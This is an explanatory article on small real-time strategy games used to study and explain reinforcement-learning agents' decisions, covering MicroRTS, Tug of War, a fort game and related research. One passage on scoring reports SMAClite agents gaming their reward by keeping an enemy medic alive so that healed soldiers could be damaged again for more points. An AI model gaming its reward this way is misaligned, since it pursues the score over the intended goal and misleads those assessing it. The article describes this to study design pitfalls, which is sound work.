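# Small real-time strategy games as testbeds for AI decision-making and explanation tools

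## Why researchers study AI decisions in small strategy games

In a real-time strategy (RTS) game, players gather resources, produce units and fight without taking turns. StarCraft II is the one AI researchers know best. Since the late 2010s, some of them have also built small strategy games that keep some RTS features and remove or simplify the rest. They train a program to play, stop the match at chosen moments, and ask how the program made its choice and whether a given explanation tool helps a person understand it. Much of the early work came from Oregon State University.

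### One minute of play

About four minutes into a match of StarCraft II, most of a player's map might still be dark, because the game shows only the ground near the player's own units (players call this the fog of war). A couple of dozen workers carry minerals and gas back to a base. The player sends one cheap unit to look at the opponent's base. For a few seconds before the unit dies, the player can see a building that produces aircraft. The player now has enough minerals for a second base, soldiers, or defences against aircraft that may never come. The second base would bring in more minerals later but cannot fight. The game does not pause while the player decides, and a skirmish starts on the far side of the map.

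Within a single minute, a player in a small real-time strategy game has to direct many units at once and commit to purchases whose effects come much later. The opponent has their own plans, and part of the map stays hidden throughout.

Researchers call a trained program that plays the game an *agent*. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the units are, how healthy they are, and how many minerals each side holds. Under fog of war, the agent receives only the visible part of the state. An *action* is an order such as "start a second base". A *reward* is a number that the designers attach to events, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or smaller amounts during the game for damage to enemy units. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns this rule by playing many games, while a training algorithm,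 rather than a programmer, adjusts the policy so that choices that led to more reward become more likely.

Many agents choose by way of a *Q-value*, the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from an action in a state. For a state s and an action a, the quantity it estimates is

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that come after the action, E is the average over the ways the game might continue under the agent's policy, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 for a win and γ equals 1, a Q-value is just an estimated chance of winning. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the agent in the match above gives the second base 0.58, soldiers 0.55 and air defence 0.49. It starts the base. Anyone who asks why can read off the ranking and the thin margin, but the three numbers contain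 nothing about aircraft.

The numbers usually come from a *neural network*, a very large formula that takes in a numerical description of the state and returns a number for each action. (Some networks instead return the probability of choosing each action.) Training sets the weights in the formula. No single weight stands for a rule like "expand while the opponent is weak", so reading the weights directly rarely answers the question a player would ask.

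### One decision or a whole strategy

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) divides the field into local explanations, which cover specific decisions, and global explanations, which cover the policy or how the agent learns. "Why a second base now?" calls for a local explanation, and "Does this agent usually expand before it attacks?" calls for a global one. A global explanation might replace the policy with a simpler model that approximates it, such as a decision tree, or show selected clips of the agent at play. A person can follow every local explanation in a match and still be unable to predict the next match, or know that the agent tends to expand early without knowing why it didn't in a particular case.

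In either case, explanation tools try to improve a person's *mental model*, the understanding of how the agent works that they use to predict what it will do. The evidence that explanations help predates the work on games and is mixed. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which explanations of a machine-learning system raised the quality of people's mental models by up to 52%. It also cites a six-week study of office workers and a system that predicted when their managers could be interrupted. The workers dropped some early misconceptions, but the overall structure of their mental models hardly changed. That system mostly offered visualisations and little explanation, so the result may reflect the effect of watching a system more than the effect of explanations.

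### Why the full game makes a poor laboratory

StarCraft II would be the obvious place to study all this because it has strong players, a large audience and, since 2019, a strong agent. That year DeepMind announced AlphaStar, the first agent to reach Grandmaster, the game's top league. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. AlphaStar is now part of the subject's history, but the paper is still a good guide to how big the full game is.

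In a single action, AlphaStar chooses one of several hundred types of order, any subset of its units to carry it out, a target on the map, and when to act next. Together these give roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, an estimate that depends on how AlphaStar represents an order. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), a benchmark for language models, describes StarCraft II as having an action space of up to 300 dimensions, which is a different kind of count. A match lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, and DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), points out that the agent takes all of them before it learns whether it has won.

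Large strategy games such as StarCraft II are difficult to use in experiments. Explaining a choice partly means comparing it with the rejected alternatives, and nobody can show a participant 10²⁶ of them. A win or loss after thousands of actions is also weak evidence about the quality of any one action. Training takes a lot of computation too. The AlphaStar league trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised processors (384 in all). *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) still calls such a system infeasible for most researchers to reproduce, and cites an estimate of more than a trillion steps of play.

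Even with newer agents, it is still hard to tell which skill led to a result. In *RTSGameBench*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) test models that read both text and images on full matches of another RTS game, Beyond All Reason. They write that a full match requires resource management, scouting, coordination and planning at once, which makes it hard to trace a result to any one of them. So they added five small scenarios, each built around one demand.

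### What players notice, and what they miss

Penney and colleagues recruited twenty students with at least ten hours of StarCraft experience, excluding computer science students. Working in pairs, the students watched a sixteen-minute replay of a match. The researchers told them that one player was an AI with some flaws, but both were in fact human professionals, because the team could not find an AI that played well enough. The pairs could pause, rewind and click on anything as they wrote down each "key decision point", meaning an event critically important to the outcome.

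The ten pairs wrote down 228 decisions in total. Their lists differed a great deal, although they all had the same replay. One pair noted a single decision about building or production while another noted 21, and decisions about fighting ranged from four to 28. The pairs spent from about 20 minutes to just over an hour on the replay.

Participants also did not reliably catch the decisions they themselves thought important. Eight of the ten pairs flagged expansions (decisions to build a new base), and each of those eight flagged at least three, but only one pair flagged all eight expansions in the replay's log. Penney and colleagues traced nine of the misses to something else on the screen that had distracted the pair, which in eight cases was units fighting or about to fight. Crowding does not fully explain the misses, since some pairs missed an expansion ninety seconds in, when the game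 held just 13 objects. Participants did worse with scouting, which they called critical but mostly stopped recording once the fighting began, even though the scouting continued.

To test an explanation tool, an experimenter needs all participants to stop at the same decision. If one participant is thinking about a battle and another about a base, their answers may differ because of where they were looking rather than because of the tool.

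The kinds of questions the pairs asked each other were also unexpected. Earlier research on other systems had found that users mostly want to know why. Here, 148 of the 202 questions were about what was happening or had happened, and only 21 were about why a player did or did not do something. About half of the why questions followed a surprise. Two pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions and four pairs asked ten in total, so the proportions mostly reflect those two pairs and may not hold for players in general.

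Professional commentators, known as shoutcasters, provide a larger sample of explanations. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) took ten games from top tournaments, each with two commentators, and sorted 1,024 of their explanations by the question each one answered. An explanation could fall into more than one category.

| Question answered | Explanations |
|---|---|
| What is happening, or what did the player do? | 595 |
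| What could happen, or could have happened? | 376 |
| How does one play this, as a rule? | 233 |
| How good was that action? | 112 |
| Why did the player do it? | 27 |
| Why did the player not do it? | 6 |

Dodge and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why commentators rarely explain why a player did something. The audience may be expert enough that the play seldom surprises them, or the commentators may lack the time, since they would have to connect an earlier event to a present or future one while the match continues. Commentators did have quicker substitutes, such as stating a general rule. One said that with four enemy units across the map, a player needs more fighters and therefore fewer workers, which also explains why the player is not making workers.

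Lack of time seems a weaker explanation for how few "why" questions people ask, because the student pairs could pause whenever they liked and still asked few. But Penney and colleagues acknowledge that people may not bother to ask a partner who probably doesn't know the answer. Neither study settles whether someone who had to vouch for an agent's decisions would want more reasons than a spectator does.

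The commentators kept a panel of what each player was producing almost permanently on screen. When a fight was about to start, they switched to the list of units, and signs of combat prompted 30 of their 51 visits to it. They looked at totals of past losses and kills only 13 times, ten of them shortly after a fight, although many explanation systems put such performance figures first. They switched the display to what one player alone could see 36 times, usually to judge how much that player's scouting had revealed. Even these experts missed things. One pair was watching a fight at one base while a second fight destroyed a base elsewhere, and they had to work out afterwards what had happened.

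Both studies used human players, so the researchers had no policy to inspect and no Q-values to compare with what observers believed. They could record what observers looked for, but they couldn't check whether observers had understood the player correctly. That check requires an AI agent whose calculations the experimenter can inspect.

### Why Atari games are not the answer either

Researchers already had a standard set of simple games with well-understood agents, the Arcade Learning Environment. This is a collection of old Atari games on which neural-network agents had reached superhuman scores. In *Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Pocius, Neal and Fern (2019) argue that these games have the opposite problem from StarCraft. An Atari agent mostly makes small control movements, many per second, and a single movement seldom changes the outcome much. Accurately explaining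 why the paddle moved left at one instant would tell an ordinary user very little. The games also lack built-in high-level concepts, such as "base" or "army", that a better explanation could use.

Pocius and colleagues make the same complaint about the StarCraft II research software's practice scenarios, which train low-level control of units. They built three reduced StarCraft tasks in which each action is a strategic choice, such as which enemy group to attack or whether to invest in the economy. They based the design partly on the study of student pairs. The tasks offer fewer actions but keep all four kinds of decision that Penney and colleagues had found people looking for (building, fighting, moving and scouting). DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the project at a time when it was funding work on explainable AI.

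The case is plausible, but it comes from a two-page student abstract and was not tested by having participants interpret both an Atari agent and a strategy agent. The abstract also describes full StarCraft as unsolved by current techniques, but AlphaStar reached Grandmaster within months of its publication. That weakens the claim that nobody could train a good agent for the full game, but it doesn't change the cost of training one or the number of alternatives a participant would have to consider.

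### The ground between

Small strategy games are meant to offer decisions that matter, but few enough of them to study. Panda and colleagues, writing seven years after Pocius, still describe a gap between the full game, which is too resource-intensive, and the existing mini-games, where simple agents already score near the maximum. In the easiest versions of their own game, five soldiers face three enemies, and each soldier has twelve possible orders. That makes at most 12⁵, or 248,832, joint choices at a step, compared with 10²⁶ for AlphaStar. That is still too many for anyone to read through, but a participant can take in one soldier's twelve options at a glance.

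Designers can also limit the agent to a few large choices, as Pocius and colleagues did when they had it pick one of four enemy groups to attack. An experimenter can then pause the game for every participant at the same decision point, where the agent must choose, and show the agent's Q-value for each option. The experimenter can also ask participants what they expect the agent to do and compare their answers with what it does.

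Even a small game can require more than one skill. When Kim and colleagues had people rate their five scenarios, each scored highest on its intended demand, but the raters saw the other demands in it too. The researchers therefore use the scenarios to probe behaviour under a particular demand and do not claim that they measure separate abilities.

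## How the small games are built and what each one leaves out

Small RTS games vary widely in how much of a full RTS game they keep. MicroRTS keeps almost every part at a small scale. Tug of War lets players make purchases but automates the fighting. A third game, which researchers at Oregon State University built around attacks on forts, has no economy and no rival player who makes choices.

### MicroRTS

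Santiago Ontañón released MicroRTS, or μRTS, in 2013 as an open-source game for research. *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018) describes its purpose as studying the core research problems of RTS games without the engineering that a commercial game demands.

Two players share a grid in which some cells hold resources. Each player usually starts with a base and a worker. Workers collect resources and carry them back to a base, build bases and barracks, and can fight weakly. A base produces workers, and a barracks produces three kinds of combat unit, called light, heavy and ranged. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) states that buildings can't move or attack and that a resource cell disappears when it runs out.

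Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, give these statistics:

| Unit or building | Cost | Hit points | Damage per attack | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 10 | none | none |
| Barracks | 5 | 4 | none | none |
| Worker | 1 | 1 | 1 | next cell |
| Ranged | 2 | 1 | 1 | up to 3 cells |
| Light | 2 | 4 | 2 | next cell |
| Heavy | 2 | 4 | 4 | next cell |

On these numbers, a heavy unit has the same price and hit points as a light one and does twice the damage, but *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) describes heavy units as slow to move and slow to produce. It also calls them the most expensive unit, which doesn't match the equal prices above. The microRTS AI competition's *General Rules* (2025) name more than one table of unit statistics, so the two papers may be describing different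 versions of the game. Anyone comparing results from two MicroRTS studies needs to know which table each one used.

*Constrained optimization under uncertainty for decision-making problems* (2019) describes the combat units in MicroRTS as a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which heavy beats light, light beats ranged and ranged beats heavy. The first two results follow from the table. A heavy unit kills a light one with a single blow and takes two blows to die, and a light unit kills a ranged one with a single blow. The third is less certain, because a ranged unit needs four shots to kill a heavy one and dies at the first hit, so it wins only while it stays out of reach. The player therefore has to choose the right unit and also handle it well.

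Every unit can wait, and depending on its type it can also move, harvest, return resources, produce or attack. Both players give orders at the same time, and an order can take several game cycles to finish (an attack takes five). Under the competition's settings, if two units try to enter the same cell, the game cancels both moves. A player wins by destroying every enemy unit and building. If neither does so before the time limit, the game is a draw. The 2025 competition set the limit at 5,000 cycles on 16×16 maps and gave each program 100 milliseconds of computing time per cycle. Fog of war and random damage within a fixed range are both optional, as *microPhantom* (2020) explains.

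Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, connected the game to the software that most reinforcement-learning researchers already used. Their version turns the map into a tensor, which is a block of numbers with several dimensions. For a 16×16 map the block is 16×16×27, or 6,912 numbers, each of them 0 or 1. The 27 numbers for a cell fall into five groups:

- hit points (5 numbers, for 0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more)
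- resources (5 numbers, with the same steps)
- owner (3 numbers, for player 1, player 2 or nobody)
- type of unit (8 numbers, one of them for an empty cell)
- current action (6 numbers, one of them for no action)

Exactly one number in each group is 1. An idle worker with one hit point and no resources has a 1 for "one hit point", "no resources", its owner, "worker" and "no action", and the other 22 numbers are 0.

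This encoding loses some information. Because the top step is "4 or more", an undamaged base with ten hit points has the same entry as one with four, and a stock of 20 resources the same entry as a stock of four. An agent that receives only this tensor can't respond to these differences, so an explanation that says it did must be wrong. According to the documentation for the Farama Foundation's *MicroRTS-Py*, the current version of the software, the encoding has included two more numbers per cell for walls since December 2023, for a total of 29, and adds another two when fog of war is on. Models trained on the older encoding do not work with the newer code.

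### Tug of War

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe a game that their laboratory built on the StarCraft II engine. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at their own end of each lane. Units walk down their lane and attack the closest enemy automatically, so players don't give them orders.

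The game runs in waves of 30 seconds. Before each wave, a player picks one lane and spends money on production buildings there. Each building produces one unit at the start of every wave, so a building bought just before wave 10 can produce up to 31 units by wave 40. Players receive a small sum each wave, which they can increase by saving for up to three pylons, buildings that only bring in money. A pylon bought early adds income over many waves but leaves the player with fewer units in the next one.

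Of the three kinds of unit, marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings and banelings beat marines. The names come from StarCraft II, but the designers changed the statistics to balance the game, so an experienced StarCraft player can't rely on knowing how these units normally perform.

The first player to destroy either of the opponent's bases wins. If all four bases survive 40 waves, or 20 minutes, the player who owns the base with the lowest health loses. A player therefore can't give up one lane and make up for it by winning the other. Bases never regain health. Both players can see everything except the other's unspent money, which they can work out from earlier purchases. Damage varies at random, so neither player can predict exactly how a fight between two groups of units will end.

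The agent works from a reduced description of the game, called a *state abstraction*. It includes the wave number, the health of the bases, the agent's own money, both players' buildings, and the number of troops of each type in each quarter of each lane. It leaves out the exact positions and health of individual troops. A person can read the same description and disagree with the agent's choice, which is much harder when the description is 6,912 zeros and ones.

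### The fort game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built their own game for *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* so that every participant would consider the same decisions.

The map has four quadrants containing forts, towns, cities and tanks, some friendly and some hostile. Only forts and tanks can attack. At each decision point, the agent must attack one quadrant. It gains points when enemies take damage or die, and loses points when it or its friends do. Its first attack in the study, on the second quadrant, earned 121 points, 21 for damage and 100 for destroying the target. After the agent kills something, it appears on a new map with its remaining health. It aims to get the highest total score before it dies.

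Participants followed the agent through 14 decision points. The agent died four times, which split the sequence into four tasks of three or four decisions each.

The agent can't pass, so if a map has only friendly objects on it, the agent has to attack one of them. Because damage carries over to the next map, a rewarding attack now can shorten the agent's life later. This trade-off is most of the strategy in the game. Anderson and colleagues call it a simple RTS game, but it keeps only the fighting. The agent does not gather resources, produce units, scout or move anything across the map, and it faces no opponent that plans against it.

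### Other games

The StarCraft II tasks of Pocius and colleagues came out in the same year as the fort game, and one is very similar to it. In that task, five friendly soldiers stand in the centre and repeatedly choose which of four enemy groups to attack, until all five are dead. The second task is close to Tug of War with only one front. Two agents each decide whether to buy soldiers at once, build something that produces them steadily, or invest in the economy, and the soldiers attack automatically. The third task adds fog of war. Each agent invests in one of three strategies that beat one another in a cycle, and can pay to switch. It can also give up a turn of building to scout the opponent's base or block the opponent's scout.

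Other researchers wanted a fast game for training, not for studying explanations. *ELF* (2017) presents Mini-RTS, in which workers gather minerals and build barracks. The barracks produce either slow, tough close-range fighters or fast, fragile long-range ones. The software also runs a capture-the-flag game. Deep RTS, from the University of Agder in Norway, allows two to six players on a map and includes short scenarios with a single goal, such as collecting 1,000 gold.

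In CodeCraft, each player starts with one large drone and tries to destroy all of the opponent's drones. Players assemble new drones from five kinds of module: mineral storage, constructors, missiles, shields and engines (Winter, 2021, *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Bigger drones take more resources to build and move more slowly.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of battles inside StarCraft II, with no economy. A separate agent controls each soldier on one team, and the agents have to cooperate to beat a team run by the game's built-in program. SMAC is competitive in a weaker sense than the two-player games above, because the opposing team follows fixed instructions and does not learn. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht) rebuilds the challenge in Python so that researchers can run it without StarCraft II.

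New games and new uses for old ones are still appearing. In Planet Wars RTS, agents compete to control planets. Its organisers scheduled competitions at two conferences in 2026. One of those conferences also listed a MicroRTS LLM Competition, in which language models play against six standard opponents on 8×8 and 16×16 maps.

### Map and units

A smaller map is quicker to simulate and easier to take in, but it leaves players less to decide. MicroRTS offers maps of many sizes. *InnateCoder* (2025) describes a 32×32 map with two L-shaped walls, which have gaps four cells wide, and twelve resource cells in two opposite corners. A player has to think about routes and the distance between the base and the resources. Another map, 64×64, gives each player a base but no worker. Tug of War has lanes and no choice of routes, so players cannot flank or retreat.

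Using one fixed map has another drawback. Huang and colleagues' best agent beat every competition program they tested, but on a single map and always starting from the top left, so part of what looks like strategy may be knowledge of that map. The MicroRTS competition adds hidden maps to discourage people from writing programs around the public ones. Planet Wars RTS varies the rules instead. According to its *IEEE CoG 2025 Specifics*, the organisers drew several of the game's settings at random from fixed ranges.

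A designer can also keep the number of options low while varying the situations a lot. In the four-group task of Pocius and colleagues, each enemy group has three units drawn from six types. That allows 56 possible groups and about 9.8 million (56⁴) ways to fill the four positions. The agent still has only four actions, so researchers can show participants a new situation every time and ask the same question about each.

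The simplest way to design units is a small cycle in which each type beats one other. Participants can learn it in a minute and use it to criticise a purchase. But such a cycle doesn't guarantee a balanced game. In CodeCraft, Winter's agents almost always attacked immediately and rarely invested in their economy. He thought the training might have failed to find slower strategies, or that such strategies might not work in the game. If they don't work, the choice the rules offer between economy and army never matters in play, and asking an agent to explain it would be pointless.

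### How actions multiply

A player who controls several units gives an order to each of them, and the options multiply. If each of n units has k options, the player has

k × k × … × k = kⁿ

combinations, or *joint actions*. Take a light unit in MicroRTS on open ground, with no enemy next to it. It can wait or move in four directions, so k is 5. Two such units have 25 joint actions, five have 3,125 and ten have 9,765,625. Each extra unit multiplies the total by five.

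The number of joint actions grows faster when units have more options. A worker on open ground with enough resources has 13 options, because it can wait, move in four directions, or build a base or a barracks on any of its four sides. Five workers and five light units with 5 options each then have 13⁵ × 5⁵ joint actions, about 1.16 billion. The true number is a little lower, since two units can't enter the same cell and the player may not have the resources for five buildings.

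The fort game has four actions at every decision point, however many objects are on the map. A participant can look at all four and ask why the agent preferred one, without having to compare whole sequences of choices. Planning still isn't trivial for the agent, because 14 decisions allow 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, possible sequences.

Tug of War falls between these extremes, and the number of possible purchases changes during a match. Suppose every building costs 1 (a made-up price) and a player can buy any mix of the three kinds of building, but in only one of the two lanes. A player with 3 to spend has 39 options, including buying nothing. A player with 30 has 10,911. Lam and colleagues give a range from tens to tens of thousands. Saving money makes the next decision harder to explain because the agent has rejected many more alternatives.

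Designers can also reduce an agent's options by automating some actions. In StarCraft II's research software, an agent can select some workers and send them to a mineral field, and the game then finds the path, brings the minerals back and repeats the trip. In Gym-μRTS the agent has to order every step, such as moving one cell north or harvesting from the cell above. Huang and colleagues point out that this lets an agent control all its units individually, without the limits of an interface made for human hands and eyes. But as with Atari games, such small steps are hard to explain because they are below the level at which a person would discuss strategy. Zhang and colleagues therefore explain MicroRTS play through a state abstraction, the number of units of each type.

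The full rules of CodeCraft allow drones with up to ten modules of five kinds, which gives 3,002 possible designs. Winter limited his agents to eleven designs and six movements, so each drone had at most 17 actions. He also made drones shoot at the nearest enemy automatically, which changed how the agents learned to play. In training, a damaged drone was safe as soon as it moved slightly behind a healthy one. But a scripted opponent called Destroyer could choose its targets, and it killed those damaged drones. An observer who didn't know about the automatic shooting might blame the agent's judgement for a habit that made sense under the rules it had learned.

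### Timing

Tug of War has one decision every 30 seconds, and the fort game pauses until the agent has chosen. An experimenter can stop either game at a decision point without interrupting an action. Participants are also less likely to miss decisions than the student pairs, who often did.

Splitting a game into separate decisions removes some of what makes an RTS game difficult. A MicroRTS player may have one unit halfway through an attack, another halfway through producing a worker and a third waiting for an order, so there is no single moment of decision. SMAClite agents make a new choice every half second of game time, and CodeCraft agents make six a second. At that rate a retreat consists of many small choices, and an experimenter who wants to ask about it has to decide where it began.

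### Hidden information

When the whole map is visible, the agent and the participant can start from the same facts. If they disagree about a move, they must have judged the situation differently. MicroRTS is usually played this way, and the MicroRTS AI competition kept the map fully visible in its 2025 classic track. Tug of War hides only the opponent's savings.

Fully visible games leave out scouting, so an agent never has to spend resources on gathering information or act on a guess about the enemy. In CodeCraft, a drone can observe only what lies within a fixed distance. Winter's agents often sent their forces to the last place where they had seen an enemy. This worked well against copies of themselves, but against Destroyer's fast scouts it sometimes pulled the whole army away while the enemy attacked the undefended mothership. To explain that mistake, a tool would have to show what the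 agent knew and how old the information was.

Hidden information also makes it harder to decide what to show participants. If they see the whole map and the agent doesn't, a sensible guess by the agent can look like a blunder. If they see only what the agent sees, they may be unable to tell whether the guess was right.

### Randomness

In a deterministic game, the same actions from the same position always lead to the same result. A researcher can rerun a MicroRTS match from a chosen moment, change one order, and attribute any difference to that order, provided the opponent's program is deterministic too. In Tug of War, a player can make a good purchase and still lose because of unlucky damage, so judging the decision fairly takes many repetitions or a good estimate of the odds. But an agent in a deterministic game never has to weigh a safe option against one that depends on luck, which people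 often have to do in real decisions.

Agents can also memorise predictable games, and can win some SMAC scenarios without looking at the battlefield. Michalski notes in his post *SMAClite* (2023) that his version carries out the units' commands in random order at each step. He would also like to add the changes from SMACv2, a later edition that varies allied units' types and starting positions between matches.

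### Victory and scoring

Tug of War has the simplest goal, rewarding only the final win or loss, so the agent's estimates don't show what it expects to gain along the way. The fort game gives points for several kinds of event, such as damage to an enemy fort or the destruction of a city, and a researcher can report the expected points for each kind separately. But the fort game lacks a clear standard of success because there is no opponent to beat, so nobody can say whether a score of 121 on the first attack was good enough.

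Scores can also reward the wrong thing. SMAC and SMAClite give agents points for damage, with bonuses for killing enemies and for winning. In one SMAClite scenario, the enemy team includes a medic that heals its soldiers. Michalski's agents won the battle, but they left the medic alive for as long as possible so they could damage the healed soldiers again for more points. Someone watching might wrongly conclude that the agents hadn't understood how important a medic is. According to Michalski, the original SMAC doesn't produce this behaviour because agents there lose points when an enemy heals.

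### Speed of simulation

Agents learn from very large numbers of games, so a fast simulator lets a small laboratory train them. Huang and colleagues trained their best agent in about 60 hours on one machine with a single graphics processor. Deep RTS takes speed the furthest. Its developers claim more than six million steps per second on a desktop computer, or two million with graphics on, in the project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Deep RTS* page. Such figures are hard to compare between games because a step can cover very different amounts of play.

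A slow engine matters less when the game has few decisions. Tug of War runs on StarCraft II, yet Lam and colleagues trained an agent for it in only two days and judged that it would probably beat most people with some experience of the game.

Small games usually gain speed by leaving things out. SMAClite does not simulate missiles in flight or the short delay before a soldier attacks, so damage is immediate. These omissions seem to matter little for training agents to fight. Training methods rank in a similar order on SMAC and SMAClite, and training in SMAClite improved agents' results in every SMAC scenario that Michalski tested. These results don't show that a person would understand the two versions equally well.

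A MicroRTS program can try out a plan in the game's simulator during play before it acts, which the IEEE CoG's *MicroRTS Competition* page lists as a key difference from the StarCraft competition. The Tug of War agent has no simulator to use this way and has to learn from past games to predict the next wave. Its predictions can therefore be wrong even about the game's rules, such as whether a base can regain health.

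### The design choices side by side

| Design choice | MicroRTS | Tug of War | Fort game | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Grid, from 8×8 to 64×64 | Two lanes, four bases | Four quadrants | Deep RTS: grids from 10×10 to 31×31 |
| Units | Workers and three combat types | Three combat types | Forts, towns, cities and tanks | Mini-RTS: workers and two combat types. CodeCraft: drones built from modules |
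| One decision | An order for each free unit | One lane and what to buy there | Which quadrant to attack | SMAC: one order from each agent to its own unit |
| Number of options | Multiplies with every unit | Tens to tens of thousands | Four | CodeCraft: up to 17 per drone |
| Timing | Continuous; 100 milliseconds per cycle in competition | Every 30 seconds, at most 40 times | No clock; 14 decisions in the study | SMAClite: every half second of game time |
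| Hidden information | Optional fog of war | The opponent's unspent money | The maps still to come | Planet Wars RTS: none in the 2025 competition |
| Randomness | Optional, in damage | In damage | In which map comes next | SMAClite: in the order of units' commands. Planet Wars RTS: in the game's settings |
| Opponent | Another player | Another player | No rival player | SMAC: StarCraft II's built-in program |
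| End of the game | One side loses everything, or a draw at the time limit | A base falls, or the weakest base loses after 40 waves | The agent dies; only its score counts | CodeCraft: one side loses all its drones |
| Simulator | Its own, which agents can use to plan | StarCraft II | Built for the study | Deep RTS: its own, at a claimed six million steps per second |

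## How the agents learn and what can be observed of their choices

Most agents in these games start as neural networks with random weights, so their first orders are more or less random. Huang and colleagues released the code, settings and match logs for their MicroRTS agents, so readers can follow in detail how training improves the agents' orders.

### Training a MicroRTS agent

At each step, the network receives the 16×16×27 block of zeros and ones that encodes the map. Its convolutional layers compute new numbers for each cell from the numbers for that cell and its neighbours. Later layers can therefore respond to larger patterns, such as three enemy workers closing in on a base. The network outputs probabilities for the orders it could give and a *value estimate*, which is its prediction of the total future reward from the current state.

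An order to one unit is a list of eight numbers. To move the worker in column 3, row 2 of a 16×16 map one cell south, the agent issues (35, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The 35 is the worker's cell (3 + 2 × 16), 1 means "move" and 2 means "south". The other five numbers only matter for other types of order. Huang and colleagues list how many values each number can take on a map of this size, and these counts multiply to about 135 million possible orders, although their text gives about 50 million. The network needs only 334 outputs because it gives separate probabilities for the values of each number. The probability of a complete order is the product of the probabilities of its eight numbers.

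A player usually has several units waiting for orders, and Huang and colleagues compared two ways of issuing them. In Unit Action Simulation, the network picks one unit and gives it an order. The program then simulates the game with that order in place, and the network uses the result to pick the next unit. In Gridnet, the network gives an order to every cell on the map at once, and the game ignores orders to cells that don't contain one of the player's units. On a 4×5 map with two workers and a base, Gridnet produces 20 orders and the game carries out three.

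Many orders are illegal in a given state, such as harvesting from an empty cell. The rules are built into the program, so it can set the probability of every illegal option to zero and scale up the rest to add up to 1. Researchers call this *invalid action masking*. Suppose a worker has no minerals or enemies nearby, and the network assigns 0.6 to harvesting, 0.2 to moving, 0.1 to waiting and 0.1 to attacking. After masking, moving has 0.67 and waiting 0.33. Masking every illegal option improved play considerably, but masking only the illegal types of order, while leaving illegal directions and targets available, made little difference.

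A beginner almost never wins, so a reward for winning alone would teach it very little. Huang and colleagues added smaller rewards, which they chose by hand with little tuning:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Win, draw or loss | +10, 0 or −10 |
| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |
| Each valid attack order | +1 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 |

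Three combat units therefore bring more reward than a win. Future rewards also shrink by 1% per step, so a win 500 steps away adds about 0.07 to the agent's expected total, while an attack order adds 1 at once. As a result, training runs that differed only in their random seed collected similar total rewards but sometimes had very different win records. Gridnet agents earned more reward than Unit Action Simulation agents by building more barracks, producing more combat units and harvesting better, but they won and lost about as often. It can be wrong to explain every order from such an agent as an attempt to win the match.

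After each batch of play, the training algorithm updates the weights. In its simplest form, it moves them in the direction

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, Gₜ is the discounted reward that followed, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm fastest. Huang and colleagues used a refinement of this called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO replaces Gₜ with the *advantage*, which is roughly how much better things went than the value estimate predicted. It also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With their settings, if an order had a probability of 0.20 and turned out well, the algorithm gains nothing more by raising it above 0.22.

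Each agent played 24 matches in parallel. The algorithm collected 256 steps from each match (512 for Gridnet), trained the policy on that batch four times, then collected more steps with the updated policy. Training ran for 300 million steps. The best agent took 63 hours to train on a machine with one graphics processor, three virtual processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and other versions took between 37 and 117 hours.

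The agents first trained only against CoacAI, the hand-written program that won the 2020 competition, and often lost to WorkerRush, a much simpler program that attacks with workers. Huang and colleagues then assigned six of the 24 training matches to three simpler programs, which helped. Their best agent won 91% of its games when it played 100 against each of 13 programs. They ran each version with four random seeds and tested only the best of the four, so an average run would probably score lower.

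The agent had the most trouble against Droplet, a program that searches ahead and usually rushes with workers. Droplet tended to destroy the agent's first barracks, which other programs rarely did. The agent then kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources.

### Stronger agents since 2021

Since then, both neural-network and hand-written agents have won the MicroRTS competition. RAISocketAI, a PPO agent with extra fine-tuning for particular maps, won in 2023. TMA, which won in 2024, is entirely hand-written. At every step, it makes two yes-or-no decisions to choose one of four scripts, which attack or defend with workers or soldiers.

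For *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Nick Leenders and colleagues had 14 programs play one another on three 16×16 maps. RAISocketAI came first with 91% of the available points, and TMA came second with 87%. A Gridnet agent that comes with Gym-μRTS took 83% of the points on the map it had trained on. It lost every game on the other two maps, where the bases are in different positions, including those against a program that plays largely at random.

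Leenders and colleagues also trained an ordinary PPO agent and one that follows broad commands such as "produce heavy units". Neither agent had played against RAISocketAI or obiBotKenobi in training. Against RAISocketAI, the ordinary agent won 1 game in 100 and the command-following agent won 33. Against obiBotKenobi, the ordinary agent won 54 and the command-following agent won 97. These figures come from a single training run of each agent, on one map and from one starting position.

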